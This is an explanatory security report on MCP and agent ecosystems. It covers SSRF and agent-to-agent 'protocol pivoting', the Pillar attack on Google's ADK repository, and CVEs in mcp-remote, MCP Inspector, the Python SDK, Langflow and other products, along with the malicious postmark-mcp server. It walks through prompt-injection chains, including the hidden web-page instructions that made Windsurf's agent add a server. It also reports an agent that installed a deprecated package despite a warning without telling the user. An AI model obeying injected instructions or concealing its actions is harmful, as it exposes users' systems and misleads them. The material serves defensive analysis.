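In May 2026, Mohiuddin predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake, because the problem is structural. He now says his argument "stopped being a guess" with the reports from a large cloud company, a bank and a government. The reports do support his prediction, but SSRF was a common flaw in web software long before MCP, so one would expect to find it in almost any large collection of programs that fetch addresses. MCP adds a reason for developers to be less careful. Syed explains that they build servers on the assumption that tool calls come from an authorized host that has already vetted the inputs, even though a model wrote those inputs, possibly after reading a stranger's text.

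The five organizations had made the same mistake in separate code, rather than inheriting it from a shared SDK. Google's fix therefore did not correct JPMorgan's code, and each operator has to find and repair its own version of the flaw.

### When the instruction comes from another agent

The five fixes all concern how servers handle outgoing requests. Mohiuddin's second idea is that an attacker's instruction can pass from one agent to others that trust it, which he called "protocol pivoting" in a May 2026 preprint, *Protocol Pivoting*. The fixes are not evidence that Google or anyone else has confirmed this idea.

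Companies increasingly run several agents that give each other work, using standards such as Google's Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol alongside MCP. The preprint argues that each protocol's designers assumed it would operate alone, which leaves gaps when two are used together. In the attack Syed outlines, an agent reads a planted instruction and uses an MCP tool on an internal service. It then delegates a task to a second agent, which treats the task as coming from a trusted source. The second agent then deals with an outside company under the first agent's identity.

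The Google and JPMorgan flaws make the second step of this sequence more plausible because they show that an agent can be led to make a server connect somewhere it shouldn't. They are not evidence for the later steps, and the draft lists the whole pattern as an area for further analysis.

The security company Pillar Security found better evidence that one agent can be turned against another. The weakness was in the repository of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, which many teams use to build their own agents. The repository used two groups of AI agents. One group had few privileges and started work whenever someone opened an issue or pull request, so anybody could give it text to read. The other had real authority over the repository and was reserved for the project's maintainers. An outsider could manipulate the first group and use it to attack the second.

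OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), a short AI-generated entry in a public incident database, adds that attackers could have obtained credentials and tampered with pull requests. Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws after Pillar demonstrated the attack. A malicious change in a release of the kit would have reached the teams that installed it. Pillar calls this a potential software supply chain compromise, and neither account reports that anyone carried it out.

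In the GitHub demonstration, the agent that held the access read the stranger's text directly. The host could still identify the text as coming from an issue in a public repository, and a developer could use that fact, for instance to block access to private repositories from then on. An agent that receives its task from another agent usually has less information about where the text originated. The first agent may have reworded the text, and the second agent's job is to carry out such tasks. Training models to give more weight to instructions from trusted sources could even backfire here, because the first agent is a trusted source.

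A company can also miss a risk if it applies Willison's test to one agent at a time. Suppose one agent reads public issues but has no private data, while another has private data and can publish but never reads anything from outside. Neither has the full trifecta, but the two together have it once the first can send tasks to the second. A company could prevent this by treating everything an agent writes after reading outside text as outside text too. In a repository like Google's, the maintainers' agents could then do little with the public-facing agents' output until a person had reviewed it, so the maintainers would again have to do some of the work they had automated.

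## Flaws in widely shared connecting software: mcp-remote, MCP Inspector and the Python SDK

The organizations in the Mohiuddin disclosures each had to fix their own code. When many deployments share a component, one team can write the fix for all of them, but each deployment is exposed until it receives that fix. Between June 2025 and September 2026, researchers disclosed serious flaws in three such components: a connecting program called mcp-remote, a testing tool called MCP Inspector, and the official Python SDK. The flaws were conventional programming errors that an attacker could exploit without misleading a model, so a more resistant model would not have helped.

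### mcp-remote

When companies began offering remote MCP servers, most hosts could still connect only to local ones. mcp-remote runs on the user's machine, where the host treats it as a local server, and relays messages to the remote one. Setup guides from Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face included it, and BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw in mcp-remote exposes AI systems to compromise* reported more than 437,000 downloads when the flaw became public.

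When a remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of a login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser. According to JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), mcp-remote did not check the address properly, so a malicious server could send one that Windows would partly run as a command. On macOS and Linux, JFrog's researchers could launch programs this way but had little control over what the programs did. The attack happened while mcp-remote was connecting, before the user had asked the agent for anything.

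The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. It affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the main maintainer, Glen Maddern, fixed it in 0.1.16. It exposed anyone who used an affected version to connect to a malicious or hijacked server, or to connect without encryption over a local network where an attacker could alter the traffic. People who connected only to well-run servers over encrypted connections were safe, so the number of people at risk is probably far below 437,000, even before allowing for repeat downloads.

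MITRE's CVE record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), lists exploitation as "none" in an entry dated 9 July 2025. JFrog published its findings that same day, so the entry doesn't show whether attackers exploited the flaw afterwards.

### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. It has a web page that the developer opens in a browser and a background program, called a proxy, that starts the servers and relays messages to them. Starting local programs is a normal part of the STDIO transport, though some dispute whether it should be. Inspector's flaw was that its proxy accepted instructions from anyone who could reach it.

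A website could reach MCP Inspector through the developer's browser. Lumelsky (2025) explains in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that a 19-year-old browser flaw let public websites send requests to programs on a visitor's machine. Tenable, a security company that also found the Inspector flaw, warned that an attacker could take over a developer's computer if the developer merely visited a malicious website.

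OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.4. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.14.1, in which the proxy requires a secret token for each session and refuses requests from websites not on an approved list. Tenable counted over 38,000 downloads of Inspector a week. Some exposed users may not have known they were running it, because the Python SDK's quick-start guide recommended a command that launched it automatically. Lumelsky also found copies that anyone on the internet could reach without going through a developer's browser.

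There is one report of real attacks, in EIP's *CVE-2025-49596*, an entry in a database of exploits. It lists the flaw as exploited, citing the security company VulnCheck. However, the entry's automated summary describes an exploit for MCPJam inspector, a different product. The report may still be right, but it needs better confirmation.

### The Python SDK

The Python SDK's flaw also involved logins. When a client needs an OAuth token, it relies on the MCP server to identify the login service. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that affected versions did not always check the server's response. A malicious server could direct the client to a login service run by the attacker, or provide login details that named the real service but made the client send the credentials elsewhere.

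The client then sent the attacker its client secret (the application's long-lived password at the login service), the one-time code issued after a login, and a proof key that is supposed to make a stolen code useless. With these, the attacker could get a valid token from the real service. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test and got a token with all the application's permissions. If a person had to approve the login, they did so on the genuine login page and had no reason to be suspicious.

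The maintainers rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 for applications that log in without a person present and 6.5 for those where someone has to start the login. It affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, and is fixed in 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. An application was exposed only if it acted as a client over HTTP, used the SDK's built-in login code, and connected to a server that its operator did not fully control. Servers built with the SDK, local clients, and clients that supplied their own tokens were unaffected. The SDK's billion downloads therefore don't measure how many applications could have leaked credentials.

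In January 2026, the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in Anthropic's Git server, which lets agents work with code repositories. These flaws did depend on the model. The server failed to check some of the folders and options in the model's tool calls, so a prompt injection could make an agent reach files outside the repository the user had chosen. Anthropic had already fixed the flaws in releases from September and December 2025. The server is one of MCP's reference servers, which also serve as examples for other developers, who can copy its flaws without installing it.

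### From the maintainer to the user

A reported flaw may not be fixed quickly. In early 2026, the penetration tester Belt described what appears to be the same weakness in the Python SDK in *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*. Anthropic confirmed the analysis and closed the report as a duplicate, so someone had reported the weakness even earlier. In July, version 2.0 of the SDK added the missing check to one of the two ways it finds a login service. That month, Model Context Protocol also began requiring clients to verify a login service's stated identity. The rest of the fix came on 7 September.

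The maintainers had to release the fix for both version 1 and version 2. PyPI's *MCP Python SDK* advises projects that are not ready for version 2 to stay below it, so a fix in 2.2.0 alone would have missed everyone who followed this advice. Releasing it for version 1 as well took extra work, but it let these projects get the fix without rewriting their code for version 2.

Developers then had to notice that the release contained a security fix. Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which list the login check under "Behaviour changes", alongside changes to redirects and idle sessions. Maintainers sometimes release a security fix quietly to give users a head start, but attackers can still study the change in the public code, and a company that installs only security updates may leave this one for later. As of 29 September, the flaw still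 had no CVE.

For two of the SDK's login providers, according to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the correct login service. These providers use credentials that the developer obtained in advance, and the SDK can't determine which service they belong to unless the developer specifies it. Requiring the setting immediately would have broken working applications, so the maintainers added a warning and plan to require the setting in version 3. In version 1.30.0 of the SDK, Python hides this warning by default, so a developer could install the fixed version, see no warning and remain exposed.

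Many of the people at risk are users, not developers, of applications that contain the SDK. They can do nothing until the application's developer adopts the new SDK and releases an update. The update does not cancel credentials that an attacker has already taken. The Hacker News notes that a stolen client secret works until someone changes it.

MCP Inspector had a simpler version of the same problem. Developers often install it once for their whole machine, but some projects also keep their own copies. Lumelsky recommends updating every copy, because updating only the machine-wide one leaves the others vulnerable.

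A fix to a software package can also fail to reach the programs that use it. mcp-remote opened login pages with an npm package called open. So did OpenCode, an AI coding agent, and in August 2026 Pillar Security reported an almost identical flaw in it. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), someone had reported the package's risky behaviour on Windows in 2023, and its maintainers had fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode still used an older release. The publicity around mcp-remote in July 2025 had not prompted OpenCode's developers to update either.

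Anomaly, the company that makes OpenCode, released a fix on 28 September but described it as a code reorganization. It did not publish an advisory or request a CVE, saying that servers chosen by the user are "outside our trust boundary". Only the mcp-remote flaw has a CVE, so a company that relies on a scanner to find software that needs updating would have caught that flaw but missed OpenCode's.

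### Servers that nobody will repair

MCP's maintainers archived several early reference servers, so the code remains available but no longer gets security updates. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents keep installing these servers. The security company Glow calls the pattern MCPhantom.

Glow's researchers reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name. In one case, a developer asked for a GitHub server and the agent chose an abandoned one, even though GitHub maintains its own. Because every session reviewed involved a deprecated server, the 98% figure doesn't measure how often agents choose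 one. The researchers found the pattern in several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

They also found four high-severity flaws in the archived servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the server start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The host doesn't intervene, because the user has already approved the server for browsing. The maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. Nobody has seen attackers use the flaws so far.

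The deprecated packages that Glow counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, or roughly a million a month. Downloads are a poor measure of users, but the steady rate does show that people, or their agents, keep installing projects after they are archived.

Ordinary security tools help little here. Companies usually find vulnerable packages by reading the files that list a project's dependencies, but hosts often start MCP servers through npx, which downloads and runs an npm package without adding it to such a list. The four flaws also have no CVEs. The maintainers said they would consider marking the Puppeteer package as deprecated on npm, which would produce a warning. But in one session, an agent read that a package was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

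Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, thinks only fixes from the package owners would protect people who keep using these servers. Host makers could refuse to install deprecated servers, but every host would have to do so. Updating the models' knowledge would be expensive. A check by the host seems the most realistic of these options, because the host controls what runs and the check does not depend on anyone reviving an abandoned project. The check would also have to cover servers that are already installed.

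Coding agents add another shared dependency, because thousands of developers who use the same model may get the same outdated advice on which package to use. A developer who picks a package by hand might instead ask a colleague or follow a recent guide.

### One shared component or a thousand private ones

Suppose 1,000 deployments each face a 2% chance of a serious flaw in their connecting software over some period. If each has its own private connector and the flaws are independent, the expected number affected is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), about 4.4. Some deployments will almost certainly be affected, but the chance that more than 40 are is below one in 10,000.

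If all 1,000 share one component with the same 2% chance of a flaw, the average is still 20. But 20 is now an outcome that never happens. There is a 98% chance that no deployment is affected and a 2% chance that all of them are, which gives a standard deviation of 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 140. Dividing the deployments equally among a few components falls in between:

| Separate components | Average affected | Standard deviation | Chance that none is affected |
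|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.4 | about 2 in a billion |
| 10 | 20 | 44 | 82% |
| 2 | 20 | 99 | 96% |
| 1 | 20 | 140 | 98% |

With a second component, the chance that all 1,000 deployments fail is only one in 2,500, but the chance that at least 500 fail roughly doubles.

The example understates the risk of private connectors by assuming that they fail independently. Developers make the same mistakes, as the SSRF cases showed. The catalogue *mcp-security-workshop* (2026) lists the failure to check which website a request comes from in servers for Microsoft's Playwright, the Neo4j database and a tool called Vet, as well as in the official Python and TypeScript SDKs. Some of these servers may have inherited the omission from an SDK, but the developers of others probably made the same mistake themselves. The example also overstates the risk of shared components by assuming that a flaw affects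 every user. The Python SDK's flaw did not affect anyone who used the SDK only to build servers.

It also gives shared and private code the same chance of a flaw. If better review cut the shared component's chance to 0.5%, the average would drop from 20 to 5. The standard deviation would still be about 71, or 16 times that of the private connectors, because review would make a flaw in the shared component rarer but no less damaging.

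But attackers' limited time favors private connectors, because a flaw does no harm until someone finds it, and searching takes work. Suppose an attacker has time to examine 50 components. Among private connectors, they will find one flaw on average and can attack one deployment. If all 1,000 deployments share one component, the attacker needs to examine only that, and the expected number of victims is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, because one exploit works everywhere. For the shared component to do as well as the private ones, its chance of a flaw would have to fall to 0.1%, a twentieth of theirs. This advantage of private code disappears if an attacker can easily examine all 1,000 connectors, since the expected number of victims is then about 20 either way.

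### The monoculture debate and Log4j

Security researchers have argued about this for more than twenty years under the name "software monoculture", after fields planted with a single crop. *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (Geer et al., 2003) warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows and could therefore fail together. An attacker needed only one exploit, and each infected machine could help infect the others. One of the paper's proposals was that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry. The paper was published by a trade association that included some of Microsoft's competitors, but its argument about correlated failure holds regardless of who backed it.

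In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider replied that this view was too simple. Many attacks exploit badly configured systems, and experts can configure and maintain one system better than many. They suggested keeping the common software but having each computer automatically vary some of its internal details, so that one exploit would not work everywhere. This works well against attacks that depend on how a program is laid out in memory, but it would not have protected mcp-remote, Inspector or the Python SDK, because their flaws lay in what input they accepted.

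The case for concentrated scrutiny is stronger. At least two security companies, Tenable and Lumelsky's employer Oligo, found the Inspector flaw independently, and few private connectors get even one such report. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* (2026) lists seven published flaws in the Python SDK from 2025 and 2026. These advisories don't necessarily mean the SDK's code is poor, because a private connector with none has usually just not been examined.

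Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to record events, is a good test of both sides because so much software contained it. In late 2021, a researcher at Alibaba reported a flaw that let an attacker run code on a machine by getting it to log a particular kind of text. The flaw, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, had been in the library since 2013. Defenders had not reported it in eight years, even though the library was widely used and its source code was public. Popularity does not guarantee that code gets reviewed, and a small group of volunteers maintained Log4j.

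Log4j's maintainers released a fix about two weeks after learning of the flaw, though it was incomplete and they needed further releases that month. No single release could have fixed a thousand private logging libraries. But Cloudflare found attempts to exploit the flaw from 1 December, before most users had heard of it, and the fix then spread slowly. Google's researchers counted about 17,000 affected packages in the main Java registry. Most of those they had examined used Log4j only through other packages, sometimes several in a chain, and each had to update in turn.

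The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the case in 2022, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted and knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure. The damage fell well short of "all 1,000", partly because a copy of Log4j is dangerous only if an attacker's text can reach it, and partly because defenders put in so much work, including 33,000 hours at one federal department.

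Geer and his co-authors were right about correlated exposure. Their critics were right that a shared library can be repaired centrally, but their argument is weakest on getting the repair to users. Much of the work on the Log4j vulnerability went into finding where the library was installed. If an agent started an MCP server through npx, a company may have no dependency file to check.

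## The dispute over how MCP starts local programs

The developers of mcp-remote, MCP Inspector and the Python SDK acknowledged flaws in their software and fixed them. On 15 April 2026, the security company OX Security described a danger in the official MCP SDKs, which start whatever program the configuration names, even if it is not an MCP server. Anthropic declined to change this behaviour because it considers it correct. OX Security says in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that its researchers used the behaviour to run commands on six live platforms and sent more than 30 reports to the makers of affected software.

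### How the SDK starts a server

A host has to start a local server before using it. The security company Cantina quotes the code that does this in the Python and TypeScript SDKs. The host gives the SDK a program name, a list of arguments (extra words that specify what the program should do) and, if needed, environment settings. The SDK starts the program and then tries to communicate with it. If the program is not an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the program has run.

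OX's researchers noticed this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool with a form for adding MCP servers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that they entered an ordinary system command and received an error, but the command had run anyway. They first blamed the LangChain adapter that GPT Researcher uses, then traced the behaviour to the MCP SDK underneath it.

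This matters when someone other than the machine's owner can alter the configuration. Owners who write their own configuration could have started the same program themselves. But suppose a company runs an AI application on a server and lets employees add MCP servers through a web page. The employees aren't supposed to control the machine, but any program they name will run on it with the application's permissions. If the page has no login, anyone who can reach it can do the same.

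On a developer's laptop, the configuration is usually a file, and a coding agent that can edit files may be able to edit it. A prompt injection can therefore cause a new program to run on the laptop. In all these cases, the host is the confused deputy, because it uses its own privileges on an attacker's behalf.

### OX's four routes

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* names 14 affected products and sorts them by how an attacker reaches the launch settings. In nine of them, the attacker fills in the product's own settings for adding a server. Some of these products require a login, though Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications, lets anyone register.

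Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, already guarded against this by allowing only certain programs to start. The researchers got around this limit by naming a permitted program and putting their own command in its arguments.

The third route is prompt injection, and the only product with a CVE for it is the AI code editor Windsurf. When Windsurf processed a malicious web page, hidden instructions made its agent add a local server to the configuration file, and the editor started that server without asking. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all required at least one approval before such an edit. (OX's headline post lists Cursor next to Windsurf as an editor that needs no click from the user, but the same post later says that Windsurf was the only one.)

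The web pages for DocsGPT and Letta offered only remote servers, but the software behind them still accepted local ones. The researchers altered the request their browser sent and got both companies' hosted services to run a command. The headline post lists a different fourth route, malicious entries in public marketplaces, which OX tested with harmless submissions.

### Which products have fixes

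The table combines OX's April status list with its advisory as it stood in August 2026, and adds later information from IBM, which owns Langflow.

| Product | CVE | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Settings, login needed | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Settings, open registration | Patched, according to OX in April |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-17623 (from IBM) | Settings, no login in practice | Command check fixed in 1.11.0 |
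| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Hidden local option | Hosted service fixed |
| Letta | None | Hidden local option | Hosted service fixed |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Arguments of a permitted program | Warning only |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Arguments of a permitted program | Unclear |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection | No fix listed |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Settings, no login | No fix listed |
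| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Settings, no login | No fix listed |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Settings, no login | No fix listed |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Settings, no login | No fix listed |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Settings, no login | No fix listed |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Settings, login needed | No fix listed |

Three of the 14 projects have a fix for the software that people install, two have at least a repaired hosted service, and one has a warning. The other eight have no confirmed fix, though some may have released one since August. Flowise is hard to classify because the advisory lists versions above 3.1.0 as affected, which could be a mistake for versions below 3.1.0. OX's April table also put Bisheng's CVE number next to Jaaz, and The Hacker News (2026) repeated the error.

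The severity scores should also be read with care. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) rates the LiteLLM flaw 9.8 out of 10, a score that normally means an attacker needs no account. LiteLLM is a gateway through which a company's applications reach many models. In *Security Update*, its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), say that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key. That makes the flaw less severe than its score suggests, but it can still do harm, because a company may give keys to many people whom it would never let run programs on the gateway.

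Attackers have used this weakness. In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had added a closely related LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. LiteLLM let users test an MCP server before saving it, and the test ran whatever launch settings they sent. Version 1.83.7 fixed this too. GCVE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) shows that decoy systems run by the Shadowserver Foundation were still recording attempts to exploit the flaw in November, although the daily average had fallen from 65 over the previous 90 days to 29 over the previous 30.

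### What the large figures measure

OX led its announcement with 150 million downloads, 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Only the download and server figures are counts, and neither measures how many systems an attacker could take over.

OX Security explains that the 150 million figure is the number of downloads of the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs. It includes repeat downloads, projects that use an SDK only to build servers, which normally don't start other programs, and applications whose developers wrote the launch settings into the code, where users can't change them. The figure is probably closer to a month or two of downloads than an all-time total, since Anthropic's July figures imply about 100 million downloads a month in January.

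The figure of 7,000 publicly accessible servers is a closer estimate of how many could be attacked, since an attacker on the internet can at least contact them. But a reachable server may still require a login or reject new launch settings.

The 200,000 figure is OX's estimate, and "up to" makes it an upper limit. Later accounts didn't always keep that qualifier. In *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, TechTalks reported more than 200,000 potentially exposed public servers, although OX had put the number of public servers at around 7,000.

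Two smaller numbers are better measures of actual exposure. The first is the six live platforms where the researchers ran commands. The second comes from OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which reports that the researchers found 915 copies of Langflow on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Langflow gave any visitor a working session by default, so most of the 915 were probably open to takeover, though the researchers can't have confirmed this without breaking into them.

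### Whose job is it to check the command?

Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and to make clear that developers are responsible for securing their own code.

The permission argument suits coding assistants, where an agent edits a configuration file and the user can refuse. But OX found that users could approve an edit without knowing what was in it, and Windsurf did not require approval, which weakens the argument even there. The argument doesn't suit the web applications, such as LiteLLM and Fay, because the attacker who types in a program's name is the only person giving permission. Most of the CVEs involve this kind of attack.

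MCP's own consent rule has the same limit. Cantina explains that a client offering one-click setup of local servers must show the exact command, mark it as potentially dangerous and get explicit approval. This protects people from installing something by accident, but it doesn't protect a shared server whose settings page is open to people who shouldn't have access.

Anthropic's better argument, which MCPProxy (2026) spells out, is that the STDIO transport exists to start programs, so nobody can remove that ability without replacing the transport and breaking the servers that depend on it. The maintainers are open about this. Cantina quotes the line "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" from their meeting notes of 31 March 2026, two weeks before OX published. Model Context Protocol's security policy also warns that the transport "is not a sandbox". Programming languages have had functions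 that start programs for decades, and if a website passes a visitor's text to one of them, people blame the website, not the language.

OX's researchers reply that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them won't each discover the danger on their own. Earlier cases support this argument. Besides the 14 products, the advisory lists five earlier CVEs in which other researchers had found the same problem, including one in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's own testing tool. Anthropic created the protocol and still let strangers choose which program to start, so it is optimistic to expect small open-source projects to do better. However, Anthropic fixed Inspector by controlling who could send it instructions and didn't change the SDK's behaviour, which is the same approach it now tells other developers to take.

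A third view is that the finding is real but narrower than OX's headline. Smimite writes in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that calling the problem "the core of MCP" is "a little generous". Smimite points out that every affected product is a host or a similar program that launches servers. The fault is letting untrusted input reach the launch settings, so an MCP server that launches nothing cannot have it. Smimite checked a server for the compliance tool CISO Assistant and found nowhere to enter a command.

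Smimite is right about which products are at risk, and this refutes OX's claim that any developer who builds on the SDKs inherits the exposure. But Smimite goes too far in treating the Python SDK as uninvolved. The part of the SDK used for building servers is unaffected, but the client part contains the code that starts programs.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the SDK makes the danger obvious. A developer who uses the SDK directly has to fill in a field called "command", which is a fair hint of the danger. The hint is easier to miss in a product that accepts a whole block of settings from a web page and passes it to the SDK through a LangChain adapter.

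### What a restriction in the SDKs would have stopped

OX's headline post claims that a single change to the SDKs would have protected every product that uses them. The *Ox Security Report* by flyingpenguin lists the proposals, three of which concern how programs start: a switch that developers must turn on before the SDK accepts changeable launch settings, an allowlist of programs, and a rule that only commands fixed in advance may run.

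The mildest proposal is a switch. OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan told TechTalks that the SDK could block arbitrary commands by default and let developers enable them with a clearly named setting, so that nothing useful would be lost. This might well have helped DocsGPT and Letta, whose web pages offered no local servers and whose developers had little reason to allow them on a hosted service. It would have done less for LiteLLM, LangBot or Flowise, which let users add their own servers, because their developers would have had to enable the setting. They would at least have seen a warning first, and a reviewer could later have searched the code for the setting. Flowise, however, was vulnerable even though its developers already knew about the danger.

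In most of the nine products with open settings, an attacker only had to name a program on the machine to run it. An allowlist limits which programs they can name, but it has to include the ones people normally use to start MCP servers. LiteLLM's fix permits seven, including npx, Python, Node and Docker. Each of these runs whatever code its arguments specify, so an allowlist that checks only the program's name still lets whoever writes the arguments choose the code. OX got past the lists in Flowise and Upsonic this way. LiteLLM's developers also restricted the preview function to administrators, which probably gives more protection than the allowlist.

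Checking the arguments as well is hard to do correctly. In July 2026, IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* disclosed seven flaws. In one, Langflow did not properly check the command in an MCP server's configuration, the same weakness that OX had reported. Another came from an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. In a third, Langflow filtered the arguments for Docker, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine, but missed some that give the program access to the machine's files.

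Fixing the whole command in advance avoids this guessing. The user picks "calendar server" from a menu, and the application looks up the program and arguments that an administrator approved. Cantina recommends this arrangement, and it would have blocked the attacks on the web applications, including Flowise and Upsonic. The drawback is that users can't add unapproved servers, and the freedom to add them is part of the appeal of a tool like Flowise. The arrangement would have protected Windsurf's users only if the agent had been unable to edit the approved list. Cursor fixed a similar flaw more directly, by stopping its agent from writing to such files without approval.

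No change to the SDK would have protected everyone at once, because new versions reach users slowly. Strict defaults would also have stopped legitimate local servers from working until developers changed their code. OX's case is strongest for turning off local program launches by default. Adding a switch requires little work, and it would have alerted developers who had never considered whether to allow these launches, though it wouldn't have helped those who had considered it and written a faulty check.

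### Langflow after April

Langflow, which lets people build AI agents and workflows on a web page, had both weaknesses used in OX's attack, the unchecked command and the missing login. OX reported the problem on 11 January 2026 and says it got a direct acknowledgement only on 18 March. The login was missing because a feature called automatic login gave every visitor a superuser account, which has full control. On 2 July, IBM (2026) disclosed that anyone who could reach a default installation could use this feature to run code, and released version 1.10.1. Version 1.11.0 fixed the command check at the end of July.

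IBM published another bulletin on 28 October. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), it covers four flaws in every Langflow release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and only version 1.13.0 fixes them. Two are rated 9.8 for severity and can be exploited without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code on the server. A third flaw, rated 8.8, lets a user with few privileges get Langflow's built-in assistant to produce code that runs system commands. The fourth exposes poorly protected credentials.

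Langflow can also act as an MCP server and offer its workflows as tools to other AI applications. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains how the two critical flaws can be combined. A stranger requests an automatic login and receives a superuser's session. The stranger can then use Langflow's MCP connection to find the tools for building workflows, create a workflow that contains new code, and have Langflow run it. Unlike in OX's finding, the SDK never starts a program from somebody's configuration, so neither an allowlist nor OX's switch would have helped.

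The October flaws and OX's demonstration both involve the automatic login. IBM describes one of the flaws as an incomplete fix of that feature. According to Trent, earlier fixes had made the session expire sooner, but anyone who asked could still get one. IBM does not say in its bulletin whether servers with automatic login turned off are also vulnerable.

Langflow's developers wrote in the code that the setting "should only be used in development environments", yet it was on by default in version 1.12.8. They turned it off in 1.13.0. This is relevant to Anthropic's choice to answer OX with guidance, because Langflow also had guidance, and anyone who installed it without reading the code still got an open server. The comparison is imperfect because Langflow's developers could require everybody to log in, whereas an SDK can't determine which of an application's users may add a server.

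No attacks using the October flaws had been reported by early November. At the end of October, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws did not include the two critical ones, but it already listed six others in Langflow. A public module for Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing, uses the authentication flaw to list a server's tools without running any code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, advises anyone whose copy was open to the internet to replace every key stored in it. Operators who moved to 1.13.0 have since had to update to 1.13.1, which fixes a flaw in how 1.13.0 separates users' storage. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), IBM disclosed this flaw, which is unrelated to MCP, on 3 December.

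## A server that turned malicious after an update: postmark-mcp

The flaws in Langflow, mcp-remote and the Python SDK were accidental, but in September 2025 the publisher of an MCP server called postmark-mcp deliberately added a line of code that sent an outsider a hidden copy of users' outgoing email. The security company Koi, which found the change, called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

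Postmark is a service that companies use to send email such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had written an MCP server for it and put the code on GitHub. Postmark said it had not published this server on npm before the incident, so the name was still available there. Somebody else copied the code and, according to The Hacker News (2025), uploaded it to npm as postmark-mcp on 15 September.

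The early versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, put an outside address in the blind-copy field, which an email's other recipients can't see. The agent supplied the recipient, subject and text, and the server added the extra address afterwards, so the attack did not involve misleading a model. A host's approval prompt would have shown the user the details the model had written, which were all correct.

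Koi's claim that the server copied "every email" is slightly too strong. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, in which only one of the two sending tools has the extra line. The tool that fills in Postmark's stored templates lacks it. Koi lists password resets first among the stolen material, but these usually come from templates, and a company's own software normally sends them without an agent.

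The postmark-mcp update changed the code behind the tool but left its description the same. The catalogue *mcp-security-workshop* lists it, not quite accurately, as a real instance of a tool definition that changes after approval, like the fact-of-the-day tool in the WhatsApp demonstration. The catalogue's suggested remedy, having the host compare each description with the approved one, would not have detected the change.

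### How many people it reached

npm recorded 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, and this is the only measured figure for its reach. Koi's figures of 300 organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day are guesses, as Koi says itself. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, counted each of those as an organization, and gave each one 10 to 50 emails a day.

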